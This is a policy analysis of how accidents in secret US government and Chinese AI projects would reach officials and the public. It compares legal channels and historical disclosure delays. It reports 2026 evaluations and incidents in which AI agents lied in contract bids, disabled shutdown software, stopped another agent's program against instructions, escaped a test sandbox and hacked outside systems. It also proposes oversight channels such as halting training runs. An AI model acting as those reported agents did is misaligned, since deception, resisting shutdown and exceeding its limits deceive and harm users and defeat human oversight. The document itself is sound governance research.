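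Whistleblower law protects employees who take classified information to their superiors, an inspector general or Congress through the proper channels, but those who take it to a newspaper are not protected and may be prosecuted under the Espionage Act. Contractors, who would probably do much of the work, are protected under a 2013 law when they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety," but that law exempts the intelligence agencies. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse points out in *Safety Features* that this standard is a poor fit for AI because experts disagree so widely about the danger. One proposal would instead protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

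An agency can retaliate without appearing to punish an employee by suspending the employee's security clearance, and courts are very reluctant to review such decisions. An engineer who lost clearance after giving a warning would lose both the job and access to the logs that support the warning.

Some **allied governments** have the expertise to check the engineer's findings, but the engineer can't lawfully contact them. Only the US government can decide to share classified information with an ally, and the ally normally promises not to pass it on without permission. The US government has become cautious about sharing even commercial models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British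 Testers*, 2026). Conner noted that it was also unclear whether the unpublished testing framework forbids sharing with foreign governments.

So the engineer can lawfully tell perhaps a few dozen people who have the power to intervene, but not the public. The public could lawfully learn of the incident only if an official declassified it or a legislator disclosed it. Otherwise, it might stay secret for decades, as the safety assessment of the Goldsboro bombs did.

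### Is the secrecy worth it?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Situational Awareness for tight secrecy around both a model's weights and the technical discoveries behind it. The weights are the model's trained parameters, which a thief could copy as a single large file. He thinks the discoveries could be worth as much to China as ten times more computing power. In his view, the United States would have time to slow down and make its systems safe if it kept a lead of one or two years, but not if its lead were only a month or two.

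As a remedy, he proposes that researchers work in secure rooms under constant monitoring and strict compartmentalization, with prison for anyone who leaks. Data centers would have no connection to outside networks. He cites a security expert's estimate that China could probably steal the weights from even the best-protected private company if it made the theft its top priority, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance of theft below 10 percent.

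Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI Futures Project essay against secret development, used to think openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race. He changed his mind partly because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway and China to find out what is happening by spying, so secrecy would mostly keep information from Americans. He also argues that the leaders of a secret project have a strong reason to involve the president early. A president who already supported the project would tend to see a whistleblower as a traitor, and the White House could help discredit the warning.

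The disagreement over whether China can be kept out is important and hard to settle from public evidence, but the two positions conflict less than they appear to. Aschenbrenner's list of things to protect does not include the fact that a model deceived its testers, and Kokotajlo does not want to publish the weights. He proposes telling the public what the best systems can do, publishing the argument for their safety, and giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models. A government could in principle guard the weights closely and still announce accidents. But a useful accident report has to explain why the model behaved as it did, which may reveal something about how its developers trained it. Classification officers would have good reason to be cautious, and nobody would punish them for withholding too much.

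Forethought adds that competing developers have the expertise to examine each other's systems and an incentive to expose malpractice. If the government merged them, fewer outsiders could recognize a problem. A single project could have formal checks, but it could abandon them more easily, since they would be matters of policy and its survival would not depend on them. However, merging would reduce racing among Western companies. Forethought tentatively judges that centralizing is "probably net bad," mainly because it would concentrate power.

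A state project could plausibly report accidents better than companies do. A company can lose customers and investors by admitting a failure, and some companies have discouraged staff from raising concerns. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on employees they suspected of talking to the government. A state project could place inspectors with security clearances in the building, give them access to every log, and make reporting a condition of employment. It could also set one threshold for stopping work without the risk that a less careful American competitor would overtake it. The American nuclear weapons program shows that oversight inside a state project can work, since safety officials there sometimes forced the military to make expensive changes.

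This case is strongest if the aim is to get warnings to people with authority, and much weaker if the aim is to inform the public or engineers elsewhere. AI companies disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which their models had hacked other systems, and researchers and legislators could respond. Inspectors in a secret project might have learned of the same incidents sooner and in more detail, but would have had to keep them secret. The inspectors would also need to be independent of the officials who wanted the project to succeed. The testing center's informal reporting to the White House suggests that independence would be hard to maintain.

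### Channels inside the project

Hastings-Woodhouse has made the most detailed proposal for getting bad news to the leaders of a state project. One of her triggers for a report is when the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better algorithms, has grown by a set factor. AI companies have used factors between two and six for similar checks. The thresholds for reporting a dangerous capability would be well below those for stopping work, so that leaders would hear of a danger before it became intolerable.

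For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that carries urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, around 1960, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Each message goes to all its recipients at once, which avoids the long chains that lost or distorted warnings in the Soviet nuclear industry.

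The engineer who disagreed with the managers would use a dissent channel. Many agencies have one, but often it only ensures that leaders hear the objection. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version, which must end in a decision. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the technical dispute, and the employee can appeal. In the AI project, a representative could argue the case to keep the engineer anonymous, though the anonymity might not last long if only four people had seen the logs.

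Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run at once through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who stopped the run might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. A civilian board of technical experts would make the final decision. If the engineer was right and time was short, this would help more than any way of reporting the problem outside the project. It would also let a saboteur or an overanxious employee interrupt the work, but requiring approval for longer pauses would limit the disruption.

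Nearly all the reports in this design go to insiders: the board, selected officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team and a risk-monitoring team. That is sensible for stopping a dangerous training run, but developers in other countries would not learn that a common training method produces deceptive models, and voters would not learn that the board had overruled its own engineers. To inform them, the project would need a separate duty to publish. For example, staff could write each incident report in two parts from the start, with the technical secrets in one and a plain account of the failure in the other. Agencies already mark individual paragraphs of classified documents as secret or not, so the method is familiar. Someone outside the project would have to check that the public part was accurate, and Congress would have to give that person the right to see the secret part.

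## Chinese AI developers: what law and politics let them disclose

An engineer at a Chinese AI company who caught a model altering its own test results would face different rules from an engineer on an American government project. China's best-known developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, are companies, and most of their work is probably not a state secret. They must report serious security incidents to the government within hours, but the same rules don't require anyone to tell the public. Other rules limit what companies and researchers may publish.

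### What must go to the state

The current deadlines took effect on 1 November 2025, in measures issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) points out that the main duties to report were already in the country's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. The measures specify who must hear of an incident and how fast. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English translation, gives three deadlines:

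| Who runs the affected network | Deadline and recipient of the first report | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy, finance and telecommunications | 1 hour, to the responsible cybersecurity agency and the police | The agency tells national authorities of the gravest incidents within half an hour |
| Central government agencies and their affiliates | 2 hours, to their own cyberspace office | The office tells the CAC of the gravest incidents within an hour |
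| Everyone else | 4 hours, to the provincial cyberspace agency | The agency tells the CAC within an hour |

Most AI developers probably belong in the last row, though a big cloud provider might count as critical infrastructure. The reporting period starts when the operator learns of the incident. If it can't yet explain the cause, it may send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, it must send the same office a full analysis of the causes, the harm and who was responsible.

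An operator faces heavier penalties if a late, incomplete or false report causes significant harm, and may avoid punishment if it took proper precautions and reported on time. Wuhan's hospitals had much weaker incentives to report in 2019. But like those hospitals, the operator decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. It must report any incident that the measures class as at least "relatively large", such as one affecting the personal information of more than a million people, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025).

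The Data Security Law deals with harm to data. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Emergency Plan for Data Security Incidents*, which is based partly on that law, applies when data is tampered with, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used. It would clearly cover the theft of a company's training data, but not a model misleading its testers, unless the model also damaged or leaked data.

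Under separate rules in force since September 2021, a company that finds a software vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit) in its product must send the details to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The ministry passes them to the police ministry and to a national emergency-response center for computer networks.

Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, found that the reports can go on to the center's partners, which include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian intelligence service) and a known military contractor. A report meant to get a flaw fixed may therefore reach people who want to exploit it. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws. It thought the new rules were a likely reason, but it had less than a year of data.

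### What companies and researchers may not publish

The vulnerability rules also restrict publication. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) reprints them in full. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the product's maker has a fix, unless they consult the maker and the two ministries approve. They may not exaggerate the danger, and during major national events they need the police ministry's permission to publish. They also may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

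Some of these limits are ordinary good practice. Security researchers in other countries also usually wait for a fix before publishing, because publishing earlier would help attackers. The limits on telling foreigners and on publishing during political events are harder to justify on those grounds.

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) also restricts disclosure. It defines a state secret as a matter vital to national security and interests that officials have identified through legal procedures. Science and technology is one of the subjects it lists, and every company and citizen must guard state secrets. Unlike American classification, the Chinese definition can cover more than the government's own information, so officials might be able to declare a private lab's discovery secret. This is an inference from the law's wording,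 and there is no well-known example involving an AI accident.

China's secrecy law also requires officials to disclose whatever other laws require them to disclose. So China could make AI accidents public by passing a law that required it, without rewriting the secrecy law.

The 2024 revision of China's State Secrets Law added "work secrets," which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* notes that the term is not clearly defined. Geotechnopolit's *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that foreigners have overreacted to it. The provision covers information that government agencies and related bodies produce or acquire in their work, and the United States has had a similar category, "controlled unclassified information," for years. Morrison Foerster's *China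 Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* also concludes that the revision mainly affects agencies and companies with access to state secrets.

On that reading, the rules on work secrets would not stop an AI company from announcing its own accident, but they could stop an official from doing so. Once the company's report reached the CAC, the regulator could treat the report as a work secret, and an official who gave it to a journalist would be breaking the law. The government could then know about an accident within five hours, while the public would depend on the company to announce it.

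### Alibaba's punishment over Log4j

The best-documented case of a Chinese company getting into trouble over disclosure involves Log4j, free software that programs use to record their activity. By some estimates, a flaw in it left one in ten digital systems open to attack. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at Alibaba's cloud company, privately reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. By 9 December he had also warned Apache that people were discussing the flaw in security forums.

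Most security specialists would call that good conduct. Later that month the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently for not telling the ministry promptly.

It is unclear which rule Alibaba broke. The vulnerability rules allow a researcher to report a flaw to its foreign maker, so warning Apache was lawful. Their two-day deadline applies to the maker of a product, and Alibaba did not make Log4j. The ministry may instead have relied on Alibaba's partnership contract. One anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that this was more likely. Alibaba was also in trouble with the government over other matters, and had recently paid a huge antitrust fine.

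The suspension was a mild penalty, but other companies could reasonably conclude that they should tell the ministry first. *Dragon tails* tested whether the rules had reduced how many flaws Chinese researchers reported to foreign companies and open-source projects. The rules had some effect, but it was smaller and less consistent than Scott and colleagues had expected. Their data count flaws that eventually reached the maker, so they can't show whether the Chinese government now hears of them earlier.

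### Where an AI accident would fit

The 2025 measures don't mention AI. They define an incident by its harm to networks, information systems or data, and DLA Piper (2025) lists software defects and human factors among the possible causes. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and did enough harm, the company would probably have to report it, even if nobody had intended the attack.

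The engineer's discovery probably falls outside this definition, because a model that altered its own test results would have damaged nothing except perhaps those results. California's SB 53, by contrast, lists some kinds of deception by a model as reportable incidents. The Chinese measures require harm, so they also omit near misses.

A broader duty appears in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the main law as amended in October 2025. A provider that finds "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in its product must fix the problem, promptly inform users and report to the authorities. A tendency to deceive could arguably count as such a risk, but the duty covers products and services, so it might not apply to an unreleased model. The amendments also commit the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks, but they don't define an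 AI incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

The engineer could still go to the authorities. The law gives everyone the right to report acts that endanger cybersecurity, and officials must keep the whistleblower's identity secret. The engineer would have no similar protection for telling a newspaper or a foreign researcher.

If the project involved state secrets, the usual deadlines would not apply. The responsible agency sets separate rules for such incidents, and outsiders may not know what those rules require. A secret Chinese military AI project would be about as closed to the public as the American one.

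### Political pressure beyond the written rules

Managers at a Chinese company can ask lawyers what they may publish, but they also have to guess how officials will react. The pressure on them is only partly documented, and the rest is a reasonable inference from other fields.

Censorship is partly written into law. The Cybersecurity Law forbids people to use networks to spread false information that disrupts economic or social order, or to endanger the nation's reputation or interests. Wuhan's police made a similar accusation against the doctor Li Wenliang, who was right about the danger but had misidentified the virus. An engineer who posted about a suspected AI accident could easily get a detail wrong too. Chinese officials have also stopped newspapers from covering epidemics, and could do the same with AI accidents. However, none of the AI cases that became public in 2026 involved a punished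 engineer or a silenced reporter.

Some specialists have faced travel limits since 2017, when the police ministry barred cybersecurity experts from foreign hacking contests, where they had been revealing flaws for prize money. The 2024 secrecy law also restricts travel outside the mainland by people who have held state secrets, for a period after they change jobs. These restrictions would cover an AI researcher who worked on a classified project. They could also make informal warnings less likely, because researchers tell one another things at conferences that they would not put in writing.

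All network operators must assist the police and security agencies in lawful investigations, but companies' ties to the state otherwise vary. Cary and Del Rosso found that 151 cybersecurity companies together supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year to a Ministry of State Security database. Such companies have a reason not to embarrass the ministry. But this evidence concerns cybersecurity firms and doesn't show that DeepSeek or Moonshot has the same arrangement.

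Close ties to the state also don't prevent all publication. In 2017 the head of Qihoo 360, a large security company, said that software vulnerabilities were strategic resources that "should stay in China." In 2026 the company's AI security lab helped write a study of how Chinese models lie. Officials may see a laboratory study of deception as useful research and a company's accident as an embarrassment, so the freedom to publish such studies is weak evidence that a company could disclose an accident.

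### What became public in 2026

The bidding study is one of at least 20 studies and evaluations in a Reuters review of more than 200 documents. In *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, Baptista and Chen (2026) reported that agents using Chinese models had deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits placed on them. Most of these cases came from controlled experiments, many of them designed to provoke such failures. Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese model had escaped to the wider internet or evaded a shutdown.

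In the bidding study, researchers at three universities and the Qihoo 360 lab told each agent what its product could do and what a customer wanted, then asked it to bid for the contract. Agents using Alibaba's and Moonshot's models made at least one false claim in 88 percent of sessions, and those using DeepSeek's in 84 percent. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models behaved similarly. This problem became known mainly through researchers in China and reached a wide audience mainly through foreign journalists.

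Fangcun AI, a third-party safety group in Beijing whose core members come from Tsinghua University, also tested DeepSeek's latest model in October, running 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model was safer than earlier versions in several tests. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software 39 percent of the time. That fell to 2 percent when it was also explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In a long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

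The model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. Fangcun received no funding from DeepSeek and used the same public connection as any customer. The group was therefore independent of the company, but it could not examine anything that DeepSeek had not released.

In the Moonshot case, the report came from an American cybersecurity company, Frontier Security. It said in August that Kimi K3 had found its way out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, supplied by Britain's AI Security Institute. The model did not try to break into anyone else's systems, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Neither Moonshot nor the institute immediately commented. Frontier Security stood to gain something from an alarming finding, but Kimi K3 is public, so other specialists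 could try to repeat the test.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reported escapes by their own models in the preceding weeks, and some of those models had hacked outside organizations. Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Reuters that nobody knows whether similar incidents have happened in China and that they "might not be publicly reported." The American disclosures therefore do not establish that Chinese developers are hiding accidents.

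Chinese developers may have been silent partly because their models were less capable and they had fewer accidents to disclose. In July, CAC officials told a foreign diplomat that Kimi K3 was three to six months behind the leading American models. That same month, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face's systems. If similar accidents appear at similar levels of ability, Chinese developers might not have had a comparable incident until between October and January. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested something similar in September. The Kimi K3 test weakens this explanation a little, since the model could already get out of at least one sandbox.

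Developers and officials in China acknowledge the danger in general terms. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, that warns that agents can behave in an "untrustworthy" way. In September the government released its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 in English and Chinese. It describes AI's progress as "self-accelerating" and treats the possibility that AI could exceed human control as something to watch. The same month, Wang Lihong, a CAC official, called models' escapes from test environments evidence of "extreme loss-of-control risks," but did not say whether the companies involved were American or Chinese.

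These statements make it easier for Chinese researchers to study the subject, because they can point to official concern. But they are warnings about AI in general, and none reports a particular accident.

### What open-weight models let outsiders find

Several leading Chinese developers, including Moonshot with Kimi K3, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Foreigners don't need a Chinese official's permission or the company's help to look for dangers in these models that the developer missed or chose not to report. Foreign scientists had no comparable way to examine the reactors at Chernobyl or the laboratory in Sverdlovsk.

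Unlimited testing makes rare behavior easier to catch. If a model disables its shutdown software 2 percent of the time, someone who runs 20 independent tests has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it, but with 200 tests the chance of missing it falls below 2 percent. A tester with the weights can run as many tests as their computers allow, and the developer can't cut off access or quietly change the model partway through.

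The testers still see only the released model. They can't tell from its weights whether an earlier version broke out during training, an engineer objected to the release, or an agent damaged the company's own systems. They also can't tell whether the company is using a stronger model internally. If a developer kept its best model for its own research, foreigners might be studying an older model while the developer was already using a more dangerous one.

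Outside testing also comes late. By the time foreigners discover that an open-weight model is dangerous, other people have copies that the developer can't recall. The public finding is then more useful for deciding what to do about the next model than for stopping this one. A private warning before release would be a far better way to stop it.

Even this outside check depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models' weights. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source releases would go through a simplified licensing process. The draft does not cover foreigners' use of a model through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

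Kimi K3 would therefore remain available under the draft, and foreigners could still run tests like Fangcun's over the internet. Access to future models would depend on how officials use the licenses. Little would change if they approved nearly everything, but if they held back the most capable models, foreigners would lose access to the weights of the models they most needed to examine. They would then have to test those models through a service that the company could monitor or close. Officials could also have a good reason to refuse a license, since the ministry says that one of its aims is to prevent misuse, and some models may be too dangerous to publish. They could reduce the loss by letting independent testers examine such a model before deciding.

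### A US–China channel for AI incidents

Governments could also tell each other about accidents directly. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, both countries announced a communication channel for AI incidents, with an AI dialogue planned for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Chinese state media confirmed the agreement, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). The published statements give few details and don't list incidents that each side must report or set a deadline for reporting them.

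The channel would probably be most useful if an AI system crossed a border. Suppose an agent escaped from a Chinese company and broke into an American hospital's computers. American officials might take it for an attack by the Chinese government, so Beijing would have a strong reason to explain quickly. Washington would have the same reason if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. Neither government would have much reason to disclose an accident that stayed inside its own country, especially if doing so would reveal how far its research had advanced.

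Thorbecke doubts that hotlines are enough. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the Pentagon called its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line and Beijing declined the call. A hotline is also used only after something has gone wrong. She would rather let companies and researchers exchange safety information directly, since they understand the technology better than officials and could compare problems before an accident.

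This is a good idea, but Chinese participants would need legal protection. If a model escaped through an unpatched flaw in widely used software, the vulnerability rules would forbid a Chinese researcher from giving the details to a foreign AI lab, unless that lab had made the software. Companies might also be wary because Alibaba followed normal practice over Log4j and still lost its partnership for six months. The two governments could agree on a list of safety information that researchers may share, such as how a model deceived its testers, and leave software flaws and model weights off it. Until they do, a cautious Chinese manager will probably send the report to Beijing and let officials decide whether to tell anyone in Washington.

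## The cases compared: delays, press freedom and how AI differs

The accidents and near misses in this table took from a few hours to half a century to become public. Several have two delays, because people soon heard that something had happened but waited much longer for a fact that specialists needed, such as how close a bomb had come to exploding.

| Event | Who knew first | First public report | Official admission | Exposure lag | How it came out |
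|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym waste explosion, September 1957 | Plant staff; the CIA by May 1958 | Rumor in April 1958; Medvedev's article in November 1976 | 1989 | 19–23 years | An exile, a FOIA request, Soviet ecology papers |
| Windscale fire, October 1957 | Site workers | Within days | October 1957 | Days; 30 years for the inquiry's text | Contaminated milk; archive rules |
| Goldsboro bombs, January 1961 | The Air Force; Sandia by February | Crash at once; near-detonation in a 1962 book | Crash at once; safety memo in 2013 | A day; 52 years for the memo | Visible crash; FOIA request |
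| Leningrad reactor accident, November 1975 | Ministry commission, 1976 | 1991–92 | 1991–92 | About 15 years for the design fault | Inquiries after Chernobyl |
| Birmingham smallpox, August 1978 | Hospital staff and the laboratory's head | Late August 1978 | Late August 1978 | Under 3 weeks | A patient |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax, April 1979 | Laboratory staff | October 1979 | May 1992 | About 13 years | Émigrés, then the Soviet collapse |
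| Damascus missile, September 1980 | Missile crew | Within hours | Within hours, but not the warhead | Hours; 33 years for doubts about the warhead's design | Visible explosion; declassification |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Plant staff | 28 April | 28 April | Under 3 days | Swedish instruments; Soviet announcement |
| SARS in Guangdong, November 2002 | Local health workers | February 2003 | 11 February 2003 | 12 weeks; 5 months for the scale | Text messages; a surgeon's letter |
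| SARS escape in Beijing, March 2004 | A hospital | April 2004 | April 2004 | 4 weeks | Patients |
| Live anthrax from Dugway, 2004–2015 | A private company | May 2015 | May 2015 | Up to 11 years | An outside recipient |
| Ruthenium cloud, September 2017 | Presumably plant staff | Early October 2017 | None | About a week | Foreign detection |
| Nyonoksa explosion, August 2019 | Test staff | August 2019 | Partial | Days | Casualties; radiation readings |
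| Lanzhou brucella, July–August 2019 | A research institute, in November | 7 December 2019 | December 2019 | Over 4 months; more than a year for the scale | Patients |
| Wuhan outbreak, December 2019 | Hospital doctors | 30 December | 31 December | About 4 weeks; 7 weeks for its spread between people | Leaked notices |
| Minab school strike, February 2026 | US officials, within hours | Same day | None | Hours; months for the causes | Victims; leaks |
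| False report on a Chinese ship, spring 2026 | US officials checking the report | September 2026 | None | 3–6 months | Anonymous sources |

### Events come out faster than causes

In most of these cases, outsiders soon learned of anything they could see, measure or fall ill from, but facts that existed only in files took far longer to come out. The three longest lags in the table, for Goldsboro, Damascus and Windscale, all involve papers that democracies kept secret. A finding that an AI model had deceived its testers would also exist only in files, so Goldsboro may be a better guide than Chernobyl to how soon it would come out.

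The kind of government still made a large difference. Windscale and Kyshtym are the closest pair in the table to a controlled comparison. The accidents happened 11 days apart at sites that made plutonium for bombs, and both contaminated farmland. The British government announced an inquiry within a week, but the Soviet government admitted nothing until 1989. Kyshtym was the worse accident, so Soviet officials had more to hide, but they also had many more people to keep quiet.

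There are exceptions in both directions. China's health ministry reported the 2004 SARS escape within a day of the first positive test. The US Air Force would not confirm that a missile had carried a warhead, even while crews were searching for the warhead. On this evidence, the kind of government helps predict delay, but whether anyone outside the program could see the accident predicts it better.

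### Free newspapers and honest numbers

Seventeen mostly famous events can't show how much a free press matters in general. Research on famines, economic statistics and pandemic deaths covers many more countries, though it concerns open government business rather than secret programs.

The best-known claim comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who said in *Morgenthau Memorial Lecture* (1997) that no independent democracy with a relatively free press had ever had a substantial famine. Dictatorships had several, including the Chinese famine of 1958–61, which killed between 23 and 30 million people. Sen thought that political and civil rights help prevent economic and social disasters more generally, because elections and public criticism give a government a reason to act.

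Sen's claim depends on which famines count as substantial. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, cited the Bihar famine of 1966–67 in democratic India as a challenge to Sen, and objected that part of his argument relies on assumptions about human motivation. Many democracies are also rich, and rich countries seldom run out of food however they are governed, so wealth could explain why those democracies avoid famine. A comparison within one poor democracy avoids that problem.

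Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, compared India's 16 largest states from 1958 to 1992. In their model, some politicians always help people in need, some never do, and some help only if it wins votes. The third group should work harder where more voters will hear about it. To test this, they looked at whether state governments responded to falling harvests by distributing more food, and whether this response was stronger where more people read newspapers. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year.

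The response was stronger in states with higher newspaper circulation. In a state with median circulation, a 10 percent fall in food production was associated with a 1 percent rise in public food distribution. In a state at the 75th percentile, the same fall was associated with a 2.28 percent rise. Papers in local languages accounted for the effect, while English and Hindi papers made no significant difference. This makes it less likely that higher circulation merely reflected a better-educated population, since education should have raised the circulation of English papers too.

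But hungry people already knew that food was short, and voters learned from the newspapers whether their government was helping. A secret AI accident might not affect any readers, so a local reporter would have no leads.

Satellites offer one way to check whether governments tell the truth. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares official economic growth with changes in night-time light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Night-time light tends to rise with real economic activity and is hard to fake. The same increase in light went with higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, which suggests that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent. A true rate of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study.

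In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A*, Martinez says that autocracies exaggerate public investment and government consumption, which nobody else records, but not figures that others can check, such as international trade. If governments behave the same way about AI, they will be most honest about what outsiders can measure for themselves.

### Counting the pandemic's dead

COVID-19 was a larger test. A government chooses which deaths to attribute to the virus, but most countries also count deaths from all causes. Researchers can therefore estimate excess mortality, the number of deaths beyond what would be expected from earlier years, and compare it with the official COVID-19 toll.

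Karlinsky and Shayo (2026), in *Manipulation of information in times of crisis*, examined reported COVID-19 deaths in 134 countries in 2020 and 2021. They concluded that 45 to 55 percent of the governments misreported the number of deaths, nearly always reporting too few. Together these countries reported 5.08 million deaths, while the true number was about 12.47 million. Misreporting was worse where governments faced fewer social and institutional constraints. Some of the underlying data came from local journalists who had used freedom of information laws, according to Gizmodo's *Roughly Half the World's Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions*.

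Autocracies reported fewer Covid-19 deaths than democracies early in the pandemic, but Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, found no such advantage in excess mortality among the 93 countries with the best data. The gap between excess and official deaths was 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people a month larger in the most autocratic countries than in the most democratic ones. In a country of 50 million, that is about 6,350 more uncounted deaths every month. Aizenman, Cukierman and colleagues (2022), in *Gaps Between Official and Excess Covid-19 Mortality Measures*, likewise found that official counts came closer to excess mortality in countries where citizens had more voice and could hold their governments to account.

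Neumayer and Plümper point out that governments could keep their COVID-19 death counts low without inventing figures, by defining a COVID-19 death narrowly. Wuhan had similarly kept its case count down in January 2020 by counting only people with links to one market. A few governments used cruder methods. Belarus never reported more than 11 deaths a day before 18 August 2021, and Turkey stopped publishing its total number of deaths, which researchers would have used as a check.

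### Is it concealment or poor record-keeping?

Poor countries with few laboratories will miss many COVID-19 deaths even if they hide none. Many of those countries are autocracies, so some of what looks like lying could just be weak administration.

The researchers anticipated this objection. Neumayer and Plümper adjusted for income and for the World Bank's rating of each government's effectiveness, and the gap between regimes remained. Karlinsky and Shayo concluded that countries' limited ability to diagnose and report deaths could not explain most of the misreporting. An earlier draft of the night-lights study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), reported that differences in statistical capacity don't explain the exaggerated growth figures either.

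Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, studied up to 175 countries and found that states with more capable administrations underreported deaths less, and that this effect was larger in democracies. This makes sense because a government that can count its dead may still choose not to publish the number. The governments most likely to build frontier AI are all highly capable, so their willingness to disclose problems will matter more than their ability to detect them.

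These adjustments can't remove all the doubt. The World Bank's rating is a rough summary of expert opinion. Neumayer and Plümper tried four measures of democracy, and with one of them the result was not statistically significant in their larger sample of 158 countries. They say they can't prove that any particular government, except that of Belarus, underreported on purpose. Karlinsky and Shayo acknowledge that some officials may record a death as COVID-19 only when they are certain, without meaning to mislead. Autocracies very probably do hide more bad news, but these studies don't give a reliable estimate of how much more.

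Elections alone don't stop governments from hiding failures. Karlinsky and Shayo found more misreporting in countries that held elections during the pandemic, whereas Indian states distributed about 15 percent more food in election and pre-election years. An approaching election seems to make politicians keener to give help that voters will notice, and also to hide failures that voters might miss. Politicians probably hide less when other people can check what they report, and a classified program prevents much of that checking even in a democracy. Britain and the United States may therefore be much better than autocracies at reporting a pandemic but only somewhat better at reporting an accident inside a secret AI project.

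Democracies also undercount deaths without any secrecy. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, the government reported 64 deaths. A year later, a study the government itself had commissioned corrected the toll to 2,975, according to In Development's *Disaster Data's Shaky Foundations Undermine Relief*. The first figure included only people the storm killed directly, and left out those who died later as hospitals lost power and medical supplies ran out.

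Rewards for good safety figures can make the figures less reliable. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) studied a Chinese program that gave each province "death ceilings" for different kinds of accident. Officials whose province exceeded a ceiling had worse chances of promotion. Reported deaths show a sharp break at the ceilings, which suggests that officials adjusted the numbers. The program may also have saved lives, since accidental deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives. A government that judged its AI project's managers by how few incidents they reported would probably get fewer reports, and could not easily tell how much of the drop reflected better safety.

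### The accidents missing from the table

The table contains only accidents that came out, so it can't show what share of accidents governments conceal successfully. Researchers can find a hidden death toll by studying excess deaths, because deaths are recorded in other statistics, but they have no equivalent record for secret accidents.

To see how much could be missing, imagine that every hidden accident has a 3 percent chance of becoming public each year. The share known after a given time would be

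- after 10 years: 1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26 percent
- after 30 years: 1 − 0.97^30 ≈ 60 percent.

Thirty years after such accidents happened, historians would still not know about two in five of them. They would also underestimate the delays, because many of the accidents that take longest to come out would still be secret. If one such accident had happened every year for the past 30 years, about a third would be public by now, after an average delay of about nine years. The average for all the accidents, including those still to come out, would be 33 years.

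The 3 percent is made up, and a constant chance is unrealistic because exposures tend to come in bursts, as when the Soviet Union collapsed and its files opened. But the same bias affects the table whatever the true rate is. No accident in the table from after 1986 has a lag longer than about 11 years. Better instruments and the internet probably explain part of this, but if a government hid an accident in 2010 and it takes 30 years to come out, it can't appear in a table like this before 2040.

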